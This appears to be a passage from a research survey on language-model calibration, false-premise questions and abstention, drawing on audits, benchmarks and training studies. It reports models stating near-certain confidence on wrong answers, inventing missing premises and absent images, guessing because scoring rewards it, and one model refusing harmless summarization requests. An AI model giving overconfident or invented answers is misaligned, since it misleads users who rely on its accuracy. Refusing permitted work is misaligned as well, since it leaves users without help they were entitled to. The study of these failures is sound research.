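A question can also contain a falsehood. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the on-device language model that Apple offers to app developers, which has about 3 billion parameters. They asked it 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about a property of something that doesn't exist. It answered 69% of them with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100, while three open models of similar size did so on 7% to 26%. The Apple model also refused to summarize 18% of a set of harmless texts, while the others refused none, so it was not simply less cautious than they were.

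On ordinary factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones (error-detection AUROC 0.47). A classifier that used 15 text features visible to a reader, including length, readability and hedging, did barely better, with an AUROC of 0.55.

An earlier paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), was much more hopeful. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, it found that a suitable prompt can get a model to estimate the probability that it is correct, and that these estimates become better calibrated as models get larger. This doesn't contradict the audit, since a small model's stated confidence can be worthless even if a larger model, prompted in the right way, gives useful probabilities. The audit could not test internal confidence because Apple's interface doesn't provide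 token probabilities.

Repeated sampling helped here too. Pandey and colleagues asked each question five times and withheld the answer when the replies disagreed too much. On 76 questions with false premises, this reduced the rate of confident answers from 75% to 3%. On factual questions, accuracy among the remaining answers rose from 43% to 83%. But the system then answered only 28% of the factual questions, so the share of all factual questions it answered correctly fell from 43% to about 23%.

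Frontier models differ a lot in how they handle false premises. BullshitBench tests this with questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from every vendor accepted such questions at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025. Toward the end of that year, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and then Claude Opus began to push back more than 70% of the time. Not all newer models from other companies did the same. *BullshitBench v2*, by the benchmark's maintainer, petergpt, recorded in May 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chat model clearly rejected 34 of 100 questions and partly challenged another 39. Three language models grade the replies, according to the evaluation site Arena, so the percentages depend somewhat on their judgment.

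A small error in a question's premise may be harder to catch than outright nonsense. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a February 2026 audit in which six commercial chatbots answered multiple-choice questions about the day's news. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right, but the audit found that robustness dropped sharply when a question's premise was slightly wrong.

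### Missing information

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of these questions by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. They measured how often a model declined, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem.

The 20 models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4o and o1. Making a model larger had almost no effect. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often on average than the models they were built from, although the training made them more accurate on answerable questions. They often invented the missing facts in their reasoning, and they expressed more doubt there than in their final answers. A system prompt that described when to decline improved the results for both ordinary and reasoning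 models.

In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that commercial and open models declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. They then trained two open reasoning models on such questions. In 77.8% of cases, the better model after training noted in its written reasoning that information was missing, but it declined to answer in only 63.6%. It therefore noted the problem and answered anyway in at least 14% of cases.

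Gu and colleagues closed nearly all of this gap by training the models to write a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable" before starting on a solution, and to stop if the verdict was "unanswerable".

*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a reasoning model declined unanswerable problems much more often after training on a single problem with a missing premise. Training on the same problem with the missing sentence restored produced almost no gain, which is good evidence that the missing information caused the improvement, rather than the example's topic or wording. The gain from one example also suggests that the model could already recognize such problems, since a single example is unlikely to have taught it that ability.

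### How scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation for why models answer when they should decline. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than declining, and developers who optimize their models for such tests will end up with models that guess. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

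They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A guess with a 30% chance of being right would lose 1.8 points on average, while one with an 80% chance would gain 0.2.

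GPT-4 provides some support. Its probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after it learned to predict text, then became less so after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs.

The argument explains guessing better than it explains a stated confidence of 99. On most of these tests, a model would get the same point for a right answer if it added "I'm only 30% sure," so the scoring doesn't require it to sound certain. Some other part of training must contribute to the high stated confidence. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the rewards used to train reasoning models favor definite, confident replies.

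*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to training. It ranks "I don't know" below a right answer and above a wrong one, with a value c between 0 and 1 for declining. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut a small open model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%. The share of right answers fell by 3.1 percentage points. If the original model always answered, that is a fall from about 21% to 18%, and the trained model declined about 73% of the problems.

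Changing the reward was not enough by itself. With standard reinforcement learning, a model could end up declining everything. Once it did so almost every time, it produced too few right answers for training to reinforce. Arora and colleagues therefore trained the model to maximize a different quantity:

$$(1-c)\,\log p_{\mathrm{right}} + c\,\log(1-p_{\mathrm{wrong}})$$

The first term falls without limit as the chance of a right answer approaches zero, so a model that always declines is still under strong pressure to attempt the problem. The second term penalizes wrong answers.

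### Four patterns from vision

**Confidence also falls too slowly when text is garbled.** The clearest case is LLaDA, which lost 19 points of accuracy but less than one point of confidence. The cause is partly the same, since a language model's internal confidence also comes from a softmax, here over tokens. But a language model may also interpret a damaged question as a different, clear one and be justifiably confident in its answer to that question. The Apple model's stated confidence is a separate problem, because it is nearly always 99 and so can't reflect the damage.

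None of the garbled-text experiments included leading commercial models, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for them. These models are not always overconfident. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 underestimated its accuracy on undamaged visual tasks.

**Language models encode damage to their input but don't express it.** Probes detect both garbled prompts and planted errors almost perfectly, which is even stronger evidence than in vision. The cause seems to differ from that in image classifiers, where invariance training weakens the traces of damage in the later layers and the output has no label for an unreadable image. A language model can write that a question is garbled or incomplete, and in the arithmetic tests the probes worked best in the middle layers or later, so the information survives well into the network.

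Many models probably lack training that rewards them for using this information. That would explain why a system prompt, a reward for declining or even a single training example can change their behavior so much. It would also explain why frontier models from different companies differ so widely in how often they reject nonsense questions. If ability were the limit, models with similar scores on other tests should reject nonsense at more similar rates.

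**Detecting damage does not predict error.** As with images, this is because a model can answer correctly when its input is damaged and make mistakes when it isn't. But a damage score can help predict errors when the amount of damage varies, as it did in Garg and Beck's test.

A more capable model wouldn't remove this limit and could make it more noticeable. It would answer more of the damaged prompts correctly, so a larger share of the alarms would be for correct answers.

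**Language models invent missing premises, much as vision-language models describe missing images.** Object detectors instead report nothing when they can't see. Language and vision-language models probably fill in missing input for the same reason. They are trained mostly on questions that have answers, and the usual scoring gives them no credit for declining to answer. Guessing can even score well. In the Mirage study, frontier models kept most of their benchmark accuracy without the images.

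Frontier models differ most on this pattern, but doing well on one test may not carry over to another. The late-2025 Claude models usually challenged nonsense questions. Yet the models in the Mirage study, including Claude Opus 4.5, often described images that weren't there. A nonsense question contains a contradiction that the model can detect, whereas a question about an X-ray is worded the same whether or not the image is attached.
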